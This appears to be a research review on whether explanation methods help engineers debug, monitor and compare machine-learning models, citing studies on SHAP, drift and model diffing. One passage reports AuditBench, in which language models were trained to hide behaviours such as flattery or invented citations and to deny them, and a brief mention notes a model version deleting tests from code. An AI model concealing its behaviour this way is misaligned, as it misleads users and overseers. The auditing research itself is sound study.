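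Another group of agents will receive a plain description of the fault. If they still don't repair it completely, the remaining difficulty is in making the repair, not finding the cause. The researchers predict that at least one method will make repairs of at least one fault worse, by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause.

EvalXRL is so far only a design, and the follow-up paper meant to report results does not seem to have appeared yet. A high score would not prove that the agent understood the fault, since the agent has the source code and might find another way to improve performance. The EvalXRL paper also notes that the agent may remember similar bugs from its training, and that clearer documentation could raise a method's score without any change to the method.

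### What happens when an agent reads the explanation

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and to avoid admitting it. To investigate each model, an agent (Claude Haiku 4.5) could chat with it and use one additional tool. The agent then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right.

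| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Three special ways of prompting the model | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Special prompting methods, such as having the model continue raw text instead of answering a question, helped only when another model applied them well. When the agent had to use the text-continuation tool by itself, in two thirds of its runs it never did. Tools that read or altered internal activity never matched the best prompting tools overall, though some helped on models that were easier to investigate.

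Summaries of test conversations helped the agent identify some models but sometimes distracted it. In 41 of 64 runs with the summaries, it identified the models that defer to users even when the users are wrong, compared with 17 runs without them. But it identified the models with strong views on animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. When the agent had the summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often. It also misinterpreted good evidence. The summaries of one model described how its enthusiasm grew during a conversation, but the agent took this for flattery.

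Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can produce relevant evidence without improving the investigation. The gap may narrow as agents improve, and Haiku 4.5 is no longer among the strongest agents. But an engineer using a dashboard could easily make the same mistakes.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested how much a tool adds to plain examples of a model's behaviour. They trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no from ten inputs, such as the colour and horsepower of a car. Each model followed a hidden decision tree that used one to four of the inputs. A third of the models also learned to give the true reasons for their answers, a third learned to give false reasons, and the rest gave none.

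One language model received ten inputs with their outputs, along with the results of one tool, and wrote a proposed rule linking inputs to outputs. Another language model applied that rule to 90 new inputs. The table shows how often its predictions matched the outputs of the model being explained.

| Information in addition to the ten examples | Model trained to give no reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
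|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Attributions from the best method, RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| A trace of the model's internal computation | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| None, using a vote among decision trees that fit the examples | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Asking the models for their reasons was the best method when those reasons were true. Otherwise, attributions did best, though only by a few points. Most of the other tools for looking inside the models added almost nothing. The vote among decision trees did better than most of those tools without using a language model or any tool, but it had an advantage because its design assumed correctly that the hidden rule was a tree.

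The attributions were much better at showing which inputs mattered than at helping readers predict outputs. For models that gave no reasons, they raised the F1 score for naming the right inputs from 61.6% to 78.4%, but prediction accuracy by only 4.7 percentage points. To predict an output, the reader also needs to know the value at which the answer changes, which an attribution doesn't provide. The advantage was about 10 points with three examples and shrank as the number of examples grew. Maintainers can usually run their model thousands of times, so they would probably gain less.

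### Why the results may be so weak

These studies differ in who took part and in what they compared the explanations with. The table groups them by task.

| Task | Study and type of explanation | Readers | Comparison | Did it help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a model | Adebayo and colleagues, 2020: heatmaps | 54 people | None without heatmaps | Unclear |
| Trace a known fault | Amitai and colleagues: clips on request | 13 graduate students | Fixed clips | Probably |
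| Discover a fault | Adebayo and colleagues, 2022: heatmaps, concepts, training pictures | 200 people | Predictions only | No |
| Discover a fault | Weber: LIME and SHAP | 21 people, 14 of them students | None | Unclear, with few faults found |
| Discover a fault | Ribeiro and colleagues: behavioural tests | Practitioners | Working without CheckList | Yes |
| Discover a fault | Johnson and colleagues: slices | 15 people | Random mistakes | Somewhat |
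| Discover a behaviour | Sheshadri and colleagues: prompting and internal tools | A language model | Chat only | Some tools |
| Repair a fault | Enouen and Galhotra: lists of concepts | 6 people | Other uses of the same feedback | Yes, with special retraining |

Weber suggests that inexperience may explain the low success rate in the third survey. This is plausible, since the experienced developers in the second survey found the tools easier to understand. But inexperience is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because seven of the 11 professional data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues watched missed the spike at age 38.

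Weber also notes that LIME and SHAP were not designed for debugging. The better results for CheckList and slices support this, because both direct the user towards failures. Experienced developers may also use LIME and SHAP mainly to confirm what they already suspect, which Weber considers useful but risky if it only reinforces their beliefs. However, a tool built to find faults does not always help. The automated test conversations in AuditBench were designed to expose bad behaviour, but access to them slightly lowered the agent's overall success rate.

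Weber's result is hard to interpret because there was no baseline. Two discoveries would be a modest success if nobody could have found the faults without LIME or SHAP, but if most people would have found the swapped names by looking at the data, the tools may have distracted them. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a study in which professional fraud analysts judged real past transactions. Their decisions were no better when they saw LIME, SHAP or a third kind of explanation than when they saw only the model's score. These analysts used the model rather than maintaining it, but without the score-only comparison, nobody would have known that the explanations didn't help.

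None of these studies measured how many faults engineers found when given partial dependence curves, ALE curves or a surrogate tree, which are all global explanations. The poor results for heatmaps and LIME are a reason to test these global methods, but they don't show that the global methods would fail.

### What a decisive study would need

A decisive study would give engineers who maintain models professionally real faults from incident records, for which the company already knows the cause and the repair that worked. All of the engineers would have the data, the logs and a way to run the model, but only some would have an explanation. A few of the models should have no known fault, to show how often an explanation leads engineers to repair something that works.

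The researchers would also need to vary what the engineers know at the start. They would give some engineers a suspected cause to check, which would sometimes be wrong. Others would get only a symptom, such as evening forecasts that are too high, or a routine request to review the model. After each repair, the researchers would measure the model's error on later data, both where the fault occurred and everywhere else.

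Detecting an increase in correct diagnoses from 40% to 60% would take about 100 diagnoses with explanations and 100 without. If each engineer diagnosed three incidents with an explanation and three different ones without, testing one type of explanation would take about 34 engineers. That is a lot of professional time, and Chen and Talwalkar found even the fraud study hard to organise because the analysts had to fit it around their normal work.

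Coding agents could narrow down the candidate explanations first. Rachum and colleagues suggest checking the agents' results against the judgements of about 12 experienced engineers, because a language model reads structured text differently from how a person reads a chart. Until someone does this, the researchers would treat the benchmark as a filter, assuming that an explanation that doesn't help an agent is unlikely to help a person. That assumption is doubtful for curves, which a person can take in at a glance but an agent may receive as a long table of numbers.

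## Do explanations stay useful after data and models change?

Repairing the spike at zero degrees in the smaller building's model fixes one version of the model for one period of data. Next month a sensor may slip, or a retrained version may rely on different inputs. Some researchers therefore think teams should keep recomputing explanations, because a change in how a model uses its inputs can reveal faults that don't show up in accuracy figures. Many working engineers rely on the simpler approach of checking the incoming data, watching a few figures and retraining often.

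Attributions have helped engineers trace real faults to the right input, but nobody seems to have shown that attributions catch faults sooner than good data checks would.

### Data checks and frequent retraining

The engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed mostly described simple checks. They set limits on each input's values, tracked the share of missing values and checked that every record had the expected columns. When a model failed, several switched to an older or simpler one while they investigated. To find the cause, they typically compared groups of customers or records.

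These checks produce many unhelpful alerts. One engineer said the hard part was deciding when a figure should trigger an alert, because "no one knows how to set those predicate values". Another ignored most alerts and guessed that 90% needed no immediate action. When the person who chose the limits leaves, colleagues struggle to interpret them.

Teams can worry less about changing data if they retrain often. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an earlier version of the same study, quotes an engineer whose team retrained daily so that the model could never be stale for long. Retraining intervals ranged from an hour to a few months, and nobody reported a scientific way of choosing them. One team's retraining took three to four hours, so it started each run when the last one finished.

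Retraining helps when the world changes but does harm when a sensor is stuck. Shankar and colleagues warn that a team may retrain faster than it can check its data. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* notes that retraining too often takes computing power and engineers' time and creates operational risk.

Most of the bugs in the interviews were also one-offs. In one case, the value that replaced missing inputs had become corrupted. In another, half the fields in an input were empty for a "long time". Nobody writes a check for every such fault in advance, which supports using a monitor that covers all inputs in the same way.

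### How attribution monitoring works

A monitor of this kind tracks how much each input contributes to the outputs. Taly and Sato (2021), in *Monitoring feature attributions*, describe Google's version, which works roughly like this:

1. Choose a baseline, such as the training data or a month when the model worked well. Compute the attributions for its records, and average their absolute values for each input.
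2. Do the same for the live records in each new window of time, such as a day. A sample of the records is enough.
3. Compare the two averages for each input, and send an alert if the difference exceeds a threshold.
4. Trace the alert to its source, by looking for missing values, changed units or a recent change in the software that supplies the input.

None of these steps needs correct answers. The attributions for a forecast are also in kilowatts, so a threshold of, say, 5 kilowatts means the same for temperature as for occupancy. An engineer can therefore set one threshold for every input, which partly solves the problem of choosing thresholds.

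Suppose sensor B starts to read 5 degrees too high while version Q of the building model is running. Version Q adds 2 kilowatts per degree from each sensor, so every forecast rises by 10 kilowatts, and so does B's attribution. The table compares this fault with two other events.

| Event | Average reading of B | Gap between the sensors | Average attribution of B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
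| Sensor B reads 5 degrees too high | +5 degrees | 5 degrees | +10 kW | Probably worse |
| The weather is 5 degrees warmer | +5 degrees | None | +10 kW | Little change |
| The owner installs more efficient cooling | No change | None | No change | Worse |

An engineer can't tell a faulty sensor from a warm week by B's attribution alone. They also have to check sensor A, whose attribution rises by 10 kilowatts in the warm week but stays the same when only B is faulty. Comparing the two sensors' readings shows the fault more directly and requires no explanation method, but somebody has to think of doing it. A limit on plausible readings would miss the fault, since 30 degrees is as plausible as 25. The new cooling shows up only in the model's accuracy.

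Attributions are more useful for judging whether the fault matters. If the running model is version P, which ignores sensor B, the fault changes neither the forecasts nor the attributions, and the repair can wait.

The choice of average also affects whether monitoring detects a biased sensor. Suppose the true temperature is equally often 10 degrees below its mean, 5 below, at the mean, 5 above and 10 above. In version Q, B's attributions are then −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20 kilowatts, with a plain average of 0 and an average absolute value of 12. Once B reads 5 degrees too high, they become −10, 0, 10, 20 and 30. The plain average rises by 10, but the average absolute value rises only from 12 to 14, too little to cross a 5-kilowatt threshold. An engineer who worries about biased sensors should therefore track the plain average as well.

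The monitor is more useful when the correct answers arrive late. The building's meter supplies them every hour, so a steady error of 10 kilowatts would probably be visible within a day or so, and the attributions would mainly help to find the cause. If the readings came only with a monthly bill, the model could make about 700 bad forecasts before anyone could measure its error. Taly and Sato point out that the answers can take days, weeks or months in fraud detection, lending and advertising.

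### Faults found in a hospital and at Google

*Explainable AI for Trees* tested a related method on records of 147,000 hospital procedures. The researchers trained a boosted-tree model with 2,185 inputs on the first year of data to predict how long each procedure would take, then ran it on the next three years as if the hospital were using it. They divided each prediction's error among the inputs, rather than the prediction itself, to show whether an input was making the predictions better or worse.

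They deliberately introduced one fault. In the last third of the data, they recorded operating room 6 as room 13, and room 13 as room 6. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the plot for room 6 changed clearly when it happened.

They also found two problems they had not planted. Soon after the simulated deployment began, the input for general anaesthesia suddenly added a lot of error, which the researchers traced to a temporary configuration problem in the hospital's electronic records. The input for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, improved predictions at first but gradually began to make them worse. New technology and staffing had changed how long one treatment for the disorder took.

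This is good evidence that attributions can expose faults that don't show up in the overall error. But the method needs the actual duration of each procedure, so it can't detect a fault before the outcomes are known. An engineer watching live would also have had 2,185 plots to check, some of which would jump by chance. The method was compared with overall error, not with data checks. If one room was much busier than the other, a daily count of procedures per room could have revealed the swap.

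Taly and Sato report that in October 2019, Claudiu Gruia, a Google engineer, received an alert that one input had lost importance in a model that recommends content to billions of users. The model's accuracy had also dropped sharply. Gruia quickly retrained the model, which then relied on two other inputs, and its accuracy recovered. Another team produced the failed input, and a migration of its infrastructure had left the input missing from many records.

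This case can support either side. The attribution alert worked, but a count of missing values would probably have caught the same fault, and a quick retraining fixed it. Some of the engineers in Shankar and colleagues' study already keep such counts. The account also promotes a Google product that monitors attributions, and one success doesn't show how many other alerts uncovered no fault.

### Explanation shift

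A single average per input can miss changes in how inputs combine. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) instead compare all the attributions from two periods. They compute SHAP values for held-out records from the training period and for new records, then train a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. An AUC close to 0.5 means the classifier can't separate them, so the model is using its inputs much as before. A higher AUC indicates an explanation shift, and the classifier's weights show which inputs are responsible.

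In one simulation, the correct output was the product of two inputs plus some noise, and the correlation between the inputs rose from 0 to 0.2. Tests on each input separately detected no significant change (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), but tests on their attributions did (both p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁰). In another simulation, the researchers shifted an input that did not affect the output. A test on the inputs raised an alarm, but a test on the attributions did not, which would suit a team that gets too many alerts.

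However, tests on the model's outputs also handled both kinds of change correctly in the researchers' comparison, though they could not show which input was responsible. So here too, attributions seem to help more with tracing a change than with noticing it. Each simulation also used 50,000 records per period, and a test with that many records can detect differences too small to matter.

The distribution of a model's attributions can shift even when the distribution of its outputs does not. Mougan and colleagues give the example of a model that adds two inputs, one ranging from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 2. If the inputs swap ranges, the sums are distributed exactly as before, but the attributions are not. But when two records have different predictions, at least one of their attributions must also differ, as *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*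 shows.

Such an alarm may be warranted. Suppose sensor A reads 5 degrees too low and sensor B reads 5 degrees too high. Version Q's forecasts don't change, but both sensors need repair. If a technician fixed only one, every forecast would be off by 10 kilowatts.

The method can't detect concept drift, such as that caused by the new cooling equipment, and Mougan and colleagues state that it can't predict a loss of accuracy. In a test on US census data, they trained a model on Californian commuting times from 2014 and applied it to 2018 data from other states and Puerto Rico. The method found the largest shift in Puerto Rico and pointed to citizenship status. A maintainer would know to check that feature, but not whether the predictions for Puerto Rico were worse.

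### Dividing a fall in accuracy among its causes

When the correct answers arrive and show that accuracy has fallen, several things may have changed at once. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) divides the drop in accuracy among changes in the data, using the same rule from game theory that SHAP uses to divide a prediction among inputs.

Suppose the building model's average error rises from 10 to 24 kilowatts after a summer with more hot days than usual, in which the owner also installed new cooling. The engineer estimates that the error would have been 14 if only the weather had changed and 16 if only the cooling had. The shares are then

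weather: ½ [(14 − 10) + (24 − 16)] = 6 kW

cooling: ½ [(16 − 10) + (24 − 14)] = 8 kW

These add up to the full 14 kilowatts. The cooling accounts for more than half, so data from after the installation should be more useful than extra records of hot days.

Nobody observed the building with only one of the two changes, so the method estimates those cases by reweighting the old records. If hot hours are three times as common as before, each old record of a hot hour counts about three times as much.

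Zhang and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained it on data from hospitals in the US Midwest and applied it to hospitals in the South. They had removed many older patients from the training data, so they knew that age was one cause of the model's worse performance in the South. The Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities) rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this (29.5%) to age. When they added older Midwestern patients and retrained the model, its performance in the South improved by 10.8%. The new model also did better than one retrained on the 250 available Southern records, with or without the Midwestern data.

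In this rare case, a diagnosis led to a better repair than plain retraining. But the researchers had planted the cause themselves, so a real team could find the choice of repair less clear.

The engineer must also know which variables influence which others, and must have measured them all. Reweighting works only if the new conditions occurred at least occasionally in the old data. It can't handle the sensor fault, because no past hour has sensor B reading 5 degrees above sensor A.

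### Curves for models that keep learning

Some models update themselves after every record, so yesterday's effect curve may already be out of date. Redrawing a partial dependence (PD) curve from all the past records after each update would take too long. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2023), in *iPDP*, keep a running average instead. When a record arrives, they run the current model on it with the input set to each grid value in turn, and update each point on the curve:

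new point = (1 − α) × old point + α × current model's output

This takes only one model run per grid value. The setting α, between 0 and 1, controls how fast old outputs lose weight in the curve. With hourly records, their weight halves every 69 hours if α is 0.01, and every 29 days if α is 0.001. Raising α makes the curve react faster but also makes it noisier. For the office building, 69 hours would be too short, because a single weekend could make up a large part of the average.

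The grid values also follow the recent range of the input, so during a heatwave the curve extends to cover the new values as they arrive. In the researchers' artificial example, salary at first has no effect on the correct label, then begins to matter, and later moves into a new range. The PD curve for salary changes shape at the second stage, which a single importance score could not show, and covers different values at the third.

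After a sudden update, though, the running average mixes outputs from the old and new versions and may describe neither. If a new version forecasts 20 kilowatts more at every hour and α is 0.001, the curve will have risen by only 10 kilowatts after 29 days. A team that replaces its model all at once should discard the old curve and draw a new one.

### Comparing two versions

A retrained model can be more accurate and still fail on records that the old one handled correctly. Suppose accuracy rises from 90% to 92% on 10,000 records. The update might have corrected 500 errors and introduced 300 new ones, so that 96.7% of the previously correct answers are still correct. That figure is worth reporting alongside accuracy, because users may have learned when to trust the old version. Nair, Mattetti and colleagues point out in *What Changed?* that an update can even change a model's behaviour for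 some groups without affecting overall accuracy.

Engineers can train a surrogate model to describe where two versions of a model disagree. *DeltaXplainer*, the method in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023), runs both versions on the same records and marks where they disagree. It then fits a decision tree to these marks and turns the branches that predict disagreement into rules, such as "above 30 degrees and after six in the evening".

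In *Interpretable differencing of machine learning models*, Haldar, Saha and colleagues (2023) also try to show what each version does in those places. They fit surrogate trees to both versions together, so that the trees share their first splits and diverge only further down. They report that the resulting descriptions are concise and at least as faithful as those from simpler approaches.

These methods would show no difference on past records if the team replaced version P of the building model with version Q. Interventional SHAP values would reveal the update immediately, because they are nonzero for sensor B only in version Q. Explanations probably add the most to accuracy figures for updates of this kind.

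Weekly retraining can shift attribution between correlated inputs for no good reason. A monitor that tracks attributions will keep raising alarms about these shifts unless the team resets its baseline after each update.

Language models have no short list of inputs to compare. BehaviorBox, the tool by Tjuatja and Neubig, looks for kinds of text that one model predicts better than another:

1. For every word in a large collection of text, record an embedding of the word in its context, along with the probability that each model gives it.
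2. Train a network called a sparse autoencoder to break these records down into as many as 3,000 recurring features.
3. Keep a feature only if the two models' probabilities clearly differ on the words that show it most strongly.
4. Have a language model name each feature, for example "exclamation marks after emotional statements", and correct or discard the poor names by hand.

The researchers applied this to about 80 million words. The table shows three of their comparisons, with each model's perplexity per word (lower is better).

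| Models compared | Perplexity | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and 13B | 9.86 and 8.77 | The larger model is better at dialect and unusual spellings, and the smaller one at tabs in stories |
| Llama 2 7B and its chat version | 9.86 and 13.91 | The chat version is better on 17 of 26 features, including conversational phrases |
| Llama 2 7B and OLMo 2 7B | 9.86 and 9.80 | Llama is better at quotation marks and tabs, and OLMo at some other separators |

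The comparison in the second row most resembles an update. The chat version's average is much worse, but it does better on the conversational text it was meant for. In the third row, the averages are almost equal, yet comparisons between the two families produced the most features.

Tjuatja and Neubig also checked whether such differences appear in text that the models write themselves. They picked eight strings, such as tabs and commas, and counted them in 500 texts from each of the two 13B models. Six of the eight differences were significant at the 5% level, but only three (tabs, "https" and commas) would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for eight tests. The method needs the probabilities that each model gives to existing text, which a maintainer often can't get from a commercial provider.

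### When a provider replaces a language model

A team that builds on another company's language model may get updates it did not choose. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes how a provider redirected requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Such changes appear in changelogs or on deprecation pages, but not in the model's response, where an engineer would be most likely to notice them.

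The effects of changing a model's version can be large and hard to predict. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how five version changes affected models that score essays. The agreement score clearly rose after two of the changes and clearly fell after two others. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Haiku 3 preserved all the tests embedded in Python code, Haiku 3.5 removed them all, and Haiku 4.5 preserved them again.

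A model's behaviour can also change while its version name stays the same. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to chatbots every day. On several days Claude Sonnet 5 reported a different knowledge cutoff, and its answers changed on exactly those days.

An engineer first has to separate changes in a model's behaviour from ordinary randomness. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave different answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again. If a new version answers 8% of questions differently from the old one, much of that could be noise, so the engineer should also run the old version twice.

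*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) shows how to describe a change in a model in words and then check the description by counting, so that maintainers can catch one that is fluent but wrong. A language model compared answers from two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and suggested, among other things, that the newer one used more tables. The researchers then found tables in 0.7% of the older version's answers and 13.9% of the newer version's. A second method, built on a sparse autoencoder, was about as accurate but described the same change as more pipe and hyphen characters.

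*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) argues that researchers should explain the change between model versions instead of explaining each version separately. It counts a change as a behavioural shift only if the change exceeds a threshold. That threshold depends on the measure and the application, so the engineer still has to choose it.

A fixed set of test questions is simpler. In the essay-scoring study, such questions showed within hours that a provider had restricted access to one of the models. They would also have shown that Haiku 3.5 was deleting tests, if someone had included code with tests in it, but few teams would have written a check for the number of tables.

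### False alarms and cost

If a team tests 200 inputs every day and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will get two false alarms a day on average. This is true whether the tests use the inputs or their attributions. A threshold in kilowatts removes alarms about changes that barely affect the forecast, but not alarms caused by a week that really was warm.

Attribution monitors also miss some serious failures. In an example from Taly and Sato, the correct answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. In the training data the second input is always 0, so a model that returns the first input is always right. If the second input becomes 1 in every record, the model is always wrong, but the attributions stay the same because the model ignores that input. A check on the inputs would catch this at once, and Taly and Sato recommend monitoring both inputs and attributions.

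The computing time needed to explain a model's predictions depends on the type of model. *Explainable AI for Trees* introduced a fast, exact way to compute SHAP values for tree models. The researchers estimate that a general method would have needed almost two days of processor time for one dataset of 10,745 visits by kidney patients, and more than three years to include interactions. A team with another type of model can explain only a sample of its records, which saves time but makes it more likely to miss a fault in a small group.

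Engineers' attention is probably the scarcer resource. One company in Shankar and colleagues' interviews was working on another model to choose which alerts to show engineers, based on how often they had acted on similar ones.

### Replaying past incidents

Researchers could compare the two approaches by replaying the logs of past incidents with known causes. One system would use data checks, accuracy figures and scheduled retraining, and the other would add attribution monitoring. The data checks should be the ones the company had before each incident, since comparing sensors A and B seems obvious only after one has failed.

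Both systems should raise the same number of alarms per week during quiet periods, because a system that raises more alarms will catch more faults. Correct answers should arrive in the replay with the same delay as in production. The researchers would measure the time until an alarm pointed to the right input, and how much error had built up by then.

If attributions alone caught 20% of incidents and the simpler system alone caught 5%, a test on about 85 incidents would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Attributions should help most where correct answers arrive late. On-call engineers could then diagnose some of the same incidents with and without attributions. If attributions helped them find causes faster but did not raise the alarm sooner, a team could save money by computing them only after an alarm.
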